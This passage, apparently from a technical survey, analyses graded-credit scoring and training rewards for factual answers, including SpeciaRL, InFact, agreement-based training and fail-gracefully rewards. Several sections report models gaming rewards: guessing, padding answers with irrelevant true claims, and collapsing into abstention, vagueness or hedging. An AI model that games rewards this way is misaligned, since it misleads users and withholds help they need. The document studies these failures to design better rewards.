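Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 1 − log(20,313)/log(12,352,844) = 0.39, and "born in England" scores 0.28. The vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information. "X is a person" scores 0, because it fits every person in the database.

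This is the same logarithmic scale that Ellinger and Groh use for dates, except that it counts entities instead of days. It can measure some free-text descriptions, such as "a Scottish novelist", but the counts are rough. The researchers compared the results for 500 claims with estimates from a GPT-6 Astra agent that could search the web. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.75 and differed by 0.135 on average, which is more than the difference between the values for London and England.

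### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Goren and colleagues define risk as the share of claims that are unsupported. *Coverage* here means the information in the edited answer divided by the information in the first draft. Raising the threshold usually lowers both. The small model gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor in which 70% of the claims were unsupported. With a threshold of 75, risk fell to 38% and coverage to 68%, though the text still had the wrong year for Cukor's death (1993 instead of 1983). With a threshold of 98, risk fell to 17% and coverage to 18%.

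As with image labels, a smaller area under the risk-coverage curve is better. The area is the average risk over all levels of coverage. If 10% of claims were unsupported at every level, the area would be 0.10, which the table shows as 10. The table compares Selective Abstraction with deleting every claim below the threshold, over the range of coverage both methods reached.

| Model | FactScore, deletion | FactScore, abstraction | LongFact, deletion | LongFact, abstraction |
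|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Compared with deleting doubtful claims, abstraction reduced the area by an average of 20.7% for the FactScore biographies and 13.2% for LongFact. Compared with a simpler method, in which the model freely rewrites each doubtful claim, the reductions were only 7.1% and 8.3%. Most of the advantage over deletion therefore came from rewriting claims individually, and the ordered sequence of vaguer versions added less.

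Some of the advantage may also come from defining risk as the share of claims that are false. Suppose an answer has six true claims and four false ones, and the program assigns low confidence to two of the false ones. Deleting them leaves two false claims out of eight, for a risk of 25%. Replacing them with vague truths leaves two out of ten, for a risk of 20%, even if the vague truths convey almost nothing. The instructions for the final step are to omit vague statements, but the model doesn't always follow them. For example, the Cukor biography with a threshold of 98 includes "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

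Lower risk doesn't always make an answer more useful. In a blind comparison of 100 edited answers with their originals, language-model judges chose the edited answer in 58 cases and the original in 21, and rated the rest as ties. For answers from GPT-5.2, the most accurate of the five models, they chose the original in 12 of 20 cases and the edited answer in three. The curve can't show when editing is worthwhile, because that depends on how much detail is worth giving up to avoid an error.

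### Overcommitment-aware utility

The rule that Huang and colleagues used to calibrate their editing program, *overcommitment-aware utility*, does specify this. Its values are 1 for a supported original (fine) claim, 0.6 for a supported coarse one, 0 for an omitted one and −1 for an unsupported one. If the fine version has probability p of being supported and the coarse version has probability q, the expected scores are

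fine: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

coarse: 0.6q − (1 − q) = 1.6q − 1

The fine version scores better than omitting the claim when p is above 0.50, while the coarse version does so only when q is above 0.625. The fine version scores better than the coarse one when p is greater than 0.8q. This is the flat-penalty rule for hierarchies, with values of 1 and 0.6 and a penalty of 1.

The coarse version earns less when right and loses as much when wrong, so stating it requires more confidence. Someone who is 55% sure of the fine version and 60% sure of the coarse one should therefore state the fine version, which has an expected score of 0.10 points, compared with −0.04 for the coarse version.

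Every coarse version earns 0.6, however vague it is. If the day is the fine version in the birth date example, its expected score is 0, compared with 0.28 for the year, 0.52 for the decade and 0.58 for the century. An answerer who could choose the coarse wording would therefore choose the century. Huang and colleagues avoid this by having the program write one coarser version of each claim before it decides which version to use. The rule would be unsafe for grading answers that a model words itself, unless more specific coarse claims earned more.

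The program narrowly beat deletion on LongFact (0.913 against 0.902). The reported totals imply that it coarsened only about 260 of the 11,705 claims. If a coarse claim were worth 0.3 points instead of 0.6 and the program made the same choices, its lead over deletion would shrink by more than half.

Better judgments about support would not have made coarsening much more valuable. About 900 of the original claims were unsupported, and only about 250 of those had a supported coarser version. Deleting exactly the unsupported claims would have scored 0.923 points per claim, and choosing perfectly among keeping, coarsening and deleting would have scored 0.936, so the coarse option could add at most 0.013. It might add more if the model made more errors or if there were several coarser versions to choose from.

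### Dependent and duplicate claims

Claims in a biography are often right or wrong together. If a model confuses two people with the same name, many of its claims will be false at once. This correlation doesn't change the best policy under a rule that adds up points for separate claims, because the expected total is the sum of the expected scores whether or not the claims are related. It matters a lot for conformal factuality, which aims for answers with no false claims. If 20 claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 36%. If they are all true or all false together, the chance is 95%.

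Editing one claim can also make another hard to understand. Goren and colleagues checked ten biographies containing 619 claims and found 114 cases in which one claim needed context from another. Abstracting or deleting claims left only four of the dependent claims unclear, but this result may not hold for arguments, since the study tested only biographies.

When claims overlap, a grader can easily count the same information twice. Song and colleagues found that an earlier program split one sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's home on Saint Helena, into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Level-by-level scoring also gives points for each level of an answer, but the designer fixes the levels and their weights in advance, whereas the number of points in claim-by-claim grading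 depends on how the program splits the sentence. Amatya and colleagues found that two runs of VeriScore on the same answer extracted identical claims less than half the time.

Removing exact duplicates is fairly simple. TriQua counts a repeated piece of information once, and its scores agreed less well with human scores without this step. Partial overlap is harder. Someone who won the Nobel Prize in Physics is almost certainly a physicist, so an answer that states the prize adds little by also saying they are a physicist. Goren and colleagues' measure would count the information in both claims in full. An exact measure would count the people who fit both descriptions, but a long answer would require counts for many combinations of claims.

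### Scores relative to a first draft

Huang and colleagues average points over the claims in a fixed draft, and Goren and colleagues divide by the information in the first answer. Both scores can compare ways of editing the same text, but neither is suitable for ranking models that write their own. A draft with two true claims scores 1.00 under overcommitment-aware utility, while one with 40 true claims and two false ones scores (40 − 2)/42 = 0.90. Every unedited draft has 100% coverage, whether it is a sentence or a page, and coverage can even exceed 100% if a revision adds information.

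Adding up the points instead of averaging them would give longer answers credit for their extra content. The second draft would then score 38 and the first 2. But each trivial truth would earn a full point, so an answerer could raise the total without limit by writing more of them. Weighting each claim by its information would stop rewarding the claim that Einstein was a person, but it would still reward true facts that are irrelevant to the question. To prevent that, the grader needs a list of relevant facts that is the same for every model, with credit for less specific versions of each.

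## Training models with graded credit

The earlier sections described what an honest answerer should say under each rule. Developers can also use these rules as training rewards, and the outcome then depends on what the model learns.

A model's score can rise after training for several reasons. The model may state more of what it knows. It may have become vaguer on every question, including those it could have answered exactly. Or it may have become vaguer only where its confidence is low, which is the purpose of graded credit. An experiment needs measurements other than the average score to distinguish these changes.

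### Matching the best of a model's own answers

Models that describe photographs in their own words are often too vague. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* introduces SpeciaRL, a training method intended to correct this. A language model sorts each reply into one of six categories: wrong, abstention, generic ("dog" for a samoyed), less specific ("warbler" for a golden-winged warbler), specific, and more specific than the reference.

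The researchers first had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, label each picture 64 times, and kept the best reply. On photographs of flowers, food and pets, the share of labels at least as specific as the reference rose from 39.5% to 74.2%. They concluded that the model contained more knowledge than a single reply showed, although with 64 attempts, some of the best replies may be lucky guesses.

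During training, the model labels each picture ten times. A label earns 1 point if it is correct and no other correct label in the ten is more specific, and 0 otherwise. For a picture of a samoyed, "dog" earns 0 if one of the other labels is "samoyed". The algorithm then makes the labels that scored above the group's average more likely.

The researchers trained the model on 3,000 photographs of birds and tested it on other subjects. In the table, correctness is the share of replies that are not wrong, including abstentions. Specificity is the average score of those replies, where an abstention scores 0.25, a generic label 0.50, a less specific label 0.75 and any other reply 1.

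| Method | Specificity (flowers, food, pets) | Correctness (flowers, food, pets) | Specificity (cars, aircraft) | Correctness (cars, aircraft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.555 | 0.919 |
| Prompt to be specific | 0.816 | 0.832 | 0.652 | 0.890 |
| Imitating worked examples | 0.935 | 0.807 | 0.789 | 0.857 |
| Reward for exact labels only | 0.875 | 0.785 | 0.825 | 0.833 |
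| SpeciaRL | 0.920 | 0.848 | 0.818 | 0.855 |

On flowers, food and pets, SpeciaRL made the labels much more specific while average correctness stayed level. Correctness for food fell from 0.868 to 0.811, but gains for flowers and pets offset the drop. On cars and aircraft together, correctness fell by more than six percentage points. The whole decline came from aircraft, where wrong labels rose from 6.7% to 20.9% and labels at least as specific as the reference rose from 6.7% to 48.4%.

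Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong label. Suppose a label at least as specific as the reference earns 1 point, a less specific one 2/3, a generic one 1/3 and an abstention 0. The trained model then scores higher on aircraft unless the penalty exceeds about 2.2 points.

### When a generic answer earns nothing

SpeciaRL's reward can encourage guessing because a generic label earns the same zero as a wrong one whenever another sample was specific and right. Suppose nine sampled answers each name a breed, and each has a 20% chance of being right. If the tenth is "dog", it earns the point only if all nine are wrong, which has probability 0.8⁹ = 0.13. A guessed breed would earn the point with probability 0.20, so guessing has the higher expected reward even though the guess is wrong four times out of five.

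Abstaining earns a point only if every other sample is wrong or also abstains. In the test on flowers, food and pets, abstentions fell from 1.4% of replies to none.

The researchers also tried fixed rewards. One scheme gave 1 point for labels at least as specific as the reference, 0.75 for less specific ones, 0.50 for generic ones, and 0 for errors and abstentions. Under this scheme, naming a breed has a higher expected reward than answering "dog" only if the breed has more than a one-half chance of being right. On flowers, food and pets, this version had higher correctness than SpeciaRL (0.874 versus 0.848) but lower specificity (0.884 versus 0.920).

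The researchers ranked SpeciaRL first because its harmonic mean of specificity and correctness was slightly higher (0.883 against 0.878). On the point scale used above for aircraft, the fixed reward scores higher once an error loses more than about 0.76 points. All three fixed rewards that gave partial credit beat the exact-only reward on both specificity and correctness. The experiment therefore supports partial credit more clearly than it supports comparing each label with the model's best sample.

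On new bird photographs, the exact-only reward did as well as SpeciaRL. SpeciaRL labeled 93.3% of the photographs at least as specifically as the reference, while the original model reached only 59.1% even with the best of 64 attempts. Training had apparently taught the model new species, so the results on other subjects are better evidence that it learned to express knowledge it already had.

### Partial credit that never discourages a guess

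Other developers use graded rewards to help a model learn a difficult task. In *GeoVista*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to work out where a photograph was taken. The model earned 4 points for the right city, 2 for the right state or province and 1 for the right country. When they rewarded only the right city, the model did worse and used its search and zoom tools less.

For a photograph of Los Angeles, "San Francisco" earns 2 points, the same as "California". Naming a city as well as a state can therefore raise the reward but never lower it, as under deepest-match scoring. *Recognition through Reasoning* (2025) also gives partial credit for a wrong city in the right country. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) bases that credit on the distance from the true location.

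*Reasoning for Hierarchical Text Classification* (2025) awards points for each correct level of a patent's classification. *TaxonRL* (2026) rewards a model for identifying intermediate features as it works through order, family and genus to decide whether two pictures show the same species. Both tasks require a decision at the finest level, so a reward that encourages a best guess is appropriate. The same reward would give a chatbot no incentive to leave out a doubtful city. Deducting points for each wrong level, as in level-by-level scoring, would create that incentive.

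### InFact

*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) combines credit for coarse answers with a penalty for errors. A correct answer at level j earns 1/√j points, where level 1 is the most specific. Abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1 point.

If the levels for the birth date example are day, year, decade and century, a correct answer earns 1, 0.71, 0.58 or 0.50 points, respectively. The expected rewards are 0 for the day, 0.37 for the year, 0.50 for the decade and 0.49 for the century, so the decade is narrowly best. But the best reply can change with the number of levels, even when the answerer's knowledge stays the same. Adding "March 1879" as a level moves the year, decade and century down one place, and the century becomes the best reply, at 0.43 compared with 0.42 for the decade.

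Before using this reward, Cohen and colleagues train the model on corrected answers. If the model gives a true but coarse answer, they train it on an answer one level finer. If its answer is wrong, they train it to say "I don't know". This stage can teach the model new facts. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also teach a model to abstain when its answer is partly right. For example, a model that names the wrong day in the right year learns to abstain instead of giving the year.

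On GRANOLA QA, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at any level of specificity rose from 61.1% to 74.8%, and its informativeness rose from 53.4 to 64.2. All five models tested improved on both measures. Ordinary training on the most specific answers achieved much of Llama's accuracy gain, raising it to 71.5%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy only from 55.5% to 56.4%, compared with 68.8% for the full method.

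On TriviaQA, training raised Llama's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 53.5% to 70.1%, but lowered its accuracy across all questions from 53.5% to 47.2%. Much of the improvement came from declining questions. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 errors by trained models and found that 13% were much longer than the original model's answers. Two thirds of the training questions came from collections in which a more informative answer is a longer list, so the models may have learned to associate length with informativeness.

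The experiment compares InFact with prompts, confidence filters and ordinary training. It doesn't include a model whose answers are all reduced to one level of detail, so it can't show how much simply changing the usual level would have achieved.

### Training on what repeated answers have in common

Ellinger and Groh included that comparison in their November 2026 study. They asked four models for the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 prominent people, and reserved a tenth of the people for testing. Each model answered each training question 20 times. The training target was the most specific value that at least 16 of the replies supported. If the replies were usable but no value had that much support, the target was "I don't know".

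For example, all 20 of Gemma 4 31B's replies about the film director David Lean placed his death in April 1991, so that month became the standard for answers about his death. The original model had said 20 April, but the trained one said "April 1991", which is correct because Lean died on 16 April. However, replies can agree and still be wrong. Gemma placed the chemist Harold Urey's birth in 1898 instead of 1893 all 20 times, and the trained model repeated the error.

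The models learned by imitating these targets. Ellinger and Groh used their specificity-based score, with its flat penalty of 1, only to evaluate the results. As a baseline, they also computed the score each original model would have received with its more detailed answers reduced to a single level. They chose the level that scored best on the test questions, which makes this baseline hard to beat.

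| Model and subject | Original score | Best fixed level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B, dates | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, places | −0.34 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B, dates | −0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, dates | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, places | −0.19 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B, dates | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
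| Gemma 4 31B, places | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The trained model beat the original in seven of the eight cases, but it clearly beat the best fixed level in only three: dates for Ministral, and places for LFM and Qwen. The other positive differences were small enough to be due to chance. LFM gained 0.77 on dates, but giving the century every time would have achieved the same score.

For Gemma's dates, the fixed level was clearly better than training. Gemma often repeated the same wrong detail, so its replies passed the 80% agreement test too easily. On separate development questions, Gemma's date targets averaged 0.26 points, and requiring all 20 replies to agree would have raised the average to 0.36. The stricter rule covered somewhat fewer questions, and Ellinger and Groh did not retrain the model with it.

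DRAG, which combines several replies when answering, also remained competitive. It scored higher than training on places for Ministral and Qwen, although the difference was clear only for Ministral. It needs 20 replies to each question instead of one.

### Finding out what changed

Ellinger and Groh also report the scores without a penalty for errors. Comparing the two sets of scores shows how often each model was wrong, and combining that with the published accuracy gives the share of questions it declined. The last column of the next table shows the average specificity of the right answers.

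| Model and subject | Right | Wrong | No answer | Specificity when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | 14% → 56% | 86% → 14% | 1% → 30% | 0.87 → 0.32 |
| LFM, places | 31% → 48% | 65% → 8% | 4% → 44% | 0.99 → 0.37 |
| Ministral, dates | 38% → 70% | 61% → 10% | 0% → 20% | 0.98 → 0.57 |
| Ministral, places | 44% → 32% | 56% → 6% | 0% → 62% | 1.00 → 0.35 |
| Qwen, dates | 61% → 70% | 39% → 20% | 0% → 10% | 0.97 → 0.81 |
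| Qwen, places | 40% → 65% | 59% → 18% | 0% → 17% | 1.00 → 0.46 |
| Gemma, dates | 50% → 63% | 48% → 36% | 2% → 2% | 0.92 → 0.82 |
| Gemma, places | 59% → 61% | 40% → 39% | 1% → 0% | 0.99 → 0.91 |

Ministral's improvement on places came mainly from abstaining. It gave fewer right answers, and those were much less specific, but it made almost no errors. The original model would have scored higher under the same rule if the penalty for errors had been below about 0.66 points.

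The amount of correct information per question is the share of right answers multiplied by their specificity. This amount rose for dates in three models, with the largest rise in LFM, from 0.12 to 0.18. It fell slightly for Qwen's dates and fell for places in all four models. The training therefore drew out some additional knowledge about dates, but most of the gain in score came from fewer errors.

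Ellinger and Groh tested whether the trained models became vaguer where the original model had been unsure. On three other question sets, they compared the questions on which the original model was least and most confident, measuring confidence by the average log-probability of the words in its answer. The odds that a trained model gave a coarser answer were higher for the low-confidence questions in every case, by a factor of 1.3 to 11.3 according to a language-model judge. The pattern mostly held after they adjusted for the length and detail of the original answers.

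This is good evidence of selective coarsening, even in Gemma, which did worse than a fixed level on dates. A model can adjust how specific its answers are based on its confidence and still answer badly if that confidence is misplaced or its answers don't become vague enough.

### Baselines for graded credit

Very simple policies can also score well. Under Ellinger and Groh's rule, a model that always abstains scores 0, which is higher than the original models scored in six of the eight cases. Always abstaining was still hard to beat on the GRANOLA questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, which Ellinger and Groh had left out of training. Qwen was the only trained model with more right answers than wrong ones.

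Higher accuracy can be misleading here. Training raised Gemma's share of right answers on these questions from 25% to 36%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 24% to 61% because it stopped abstaining. A comparison that ranked abstentions above errors favored the original Gemma on 1,103 questions. On 916 of them, the original had abstained and the trained model had answered wrongly.

Comparing a right answer with a generic reply such as "an author" shows whether it contains any real information. After training, Qwen's accuracy on the same questions rose from 20.3% to 52.8%, but only 32.8% of its answers were both right and more specific than the generic reply. By that standard, the gain was 12.5 percentage points instead of 32.5.

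The same check is useful for SpeciaRL's combined measure, the harmonic mean of correctness and specificity. A program that called every car "a car" and every aircraft "an aircraft" would score 1 for correctness and 0.50 for specificity, which combine to 0.67. On the same pictures, the original model scored only 0.69, and SpeciaRL scored 0.83.

Training can change a model's answers whatever the targets are, so Ellinger and Groh also trained LFM on its own single replies, rewritten in the same way but without reducing their detail. Its score on dates fell from −0.74 to −0.76, whereas agreement-based targets raised it to 0.04 under the same conditions. The choice of targets therefore mattered more than the extra training. The main results come from one training run per model, so small differences between models may not repeat.

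### Collapse into the safe answer

A reward can favor the right behavior and still fail to produce it in training. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error. This is the threshold rule with t = c, but ordinary reinforcement learning often failed with it. In a maze task, the program stopped using the safe exit when c was 0.1 and always used it when c was 0.3 or more.

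The algorithm learns by comparing different outcomes, so once nearly every attempt ends in the fallback, it has few successes to learn from and the adjustments become tiny. *KARL* (2026) describes the same "abstention trap" in factual question answering. A vague answer is about as easy to produce as an abstention, so a model that earns partial credit for vague answers could presumably settle on "the 1800s" for everybody.

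Arora and colleagues instead maximize

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(probability of avoiding an error)

The first term falls without limit as successes disappear, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt the task. If an attempt's probability of success, p, is at least c, the best policy is to always try, as under the original reward. If p is lower, the original reward is highest when the model never tries, but the new formula is highest when it tries (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time. With c = 0.4 and p = 0.1, that is two thirds of the time. In practice the model may abstain more often than is optimal under the new formula, because a group of samples with no successes does not push it toward attempting the question.

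On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the method cut a 4-billion-parameter model's errors from 79.1% to 8.9% when a prompt asked for caution, while its successes fell by only 3.1 percentage points. That is a large practical improvement. However, the cautious setting corresponded to c = 0.8, and at most 67% of the model's answers were right, so it would have scored higher under its own reward by abstaining on every problem.

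Partial credit for stopping safely also improved success in Minesweeper, a game that ends when the player reveals a mine. With c = 0.5, the model completed 77.4% of the games and hit a mine in 6.0%. When trained without that credit, it completed 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that the credit taught the model to reach safer positions, from which it could finish more often. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the same c never completed a game.

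Rewards for calibrated confidence can lead to similar evasion. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a model trained with a Brier-type reward gave up on some questions instead of making an educated guess.

### Rewards for detail in long answers

Models that write long answers can get more reward for detail without being more helpful. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, adding a reward for detail raised both measured precision and the number of facts. But a judge preferred the trained model to the original in only 36.9% of comparisons, down from 43.5% without the detail reward, because the model had added true statements that had little to do with the question. Rewarding factual accuracy and relevance together raised the share to 54.4%.

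A relevance term in the reward helps only if it carries enough weight. Amatya and colleagues found that one method's reward included such a term but still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography.

If training only penalizes unsupported claims, a model can avoid the penalty by leaving things out. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) therefore adds a list of the information that a good answer to each question should contain. Covering that list counts for 40% of the combined reward and support from the sources counts for 50%, so one unsupported sentence doesn't cancel the credit for the rest.

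When the judge is lenient towards vague wording, training needs a separate safeguard against it. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, allows one hedge or "either/or" phrase per 90 words and cuts the reward by about 10% for each one beyond that. The penalty discourages systematic hedging, but it counts phrases without checking whether the model had good reason to be unsure.
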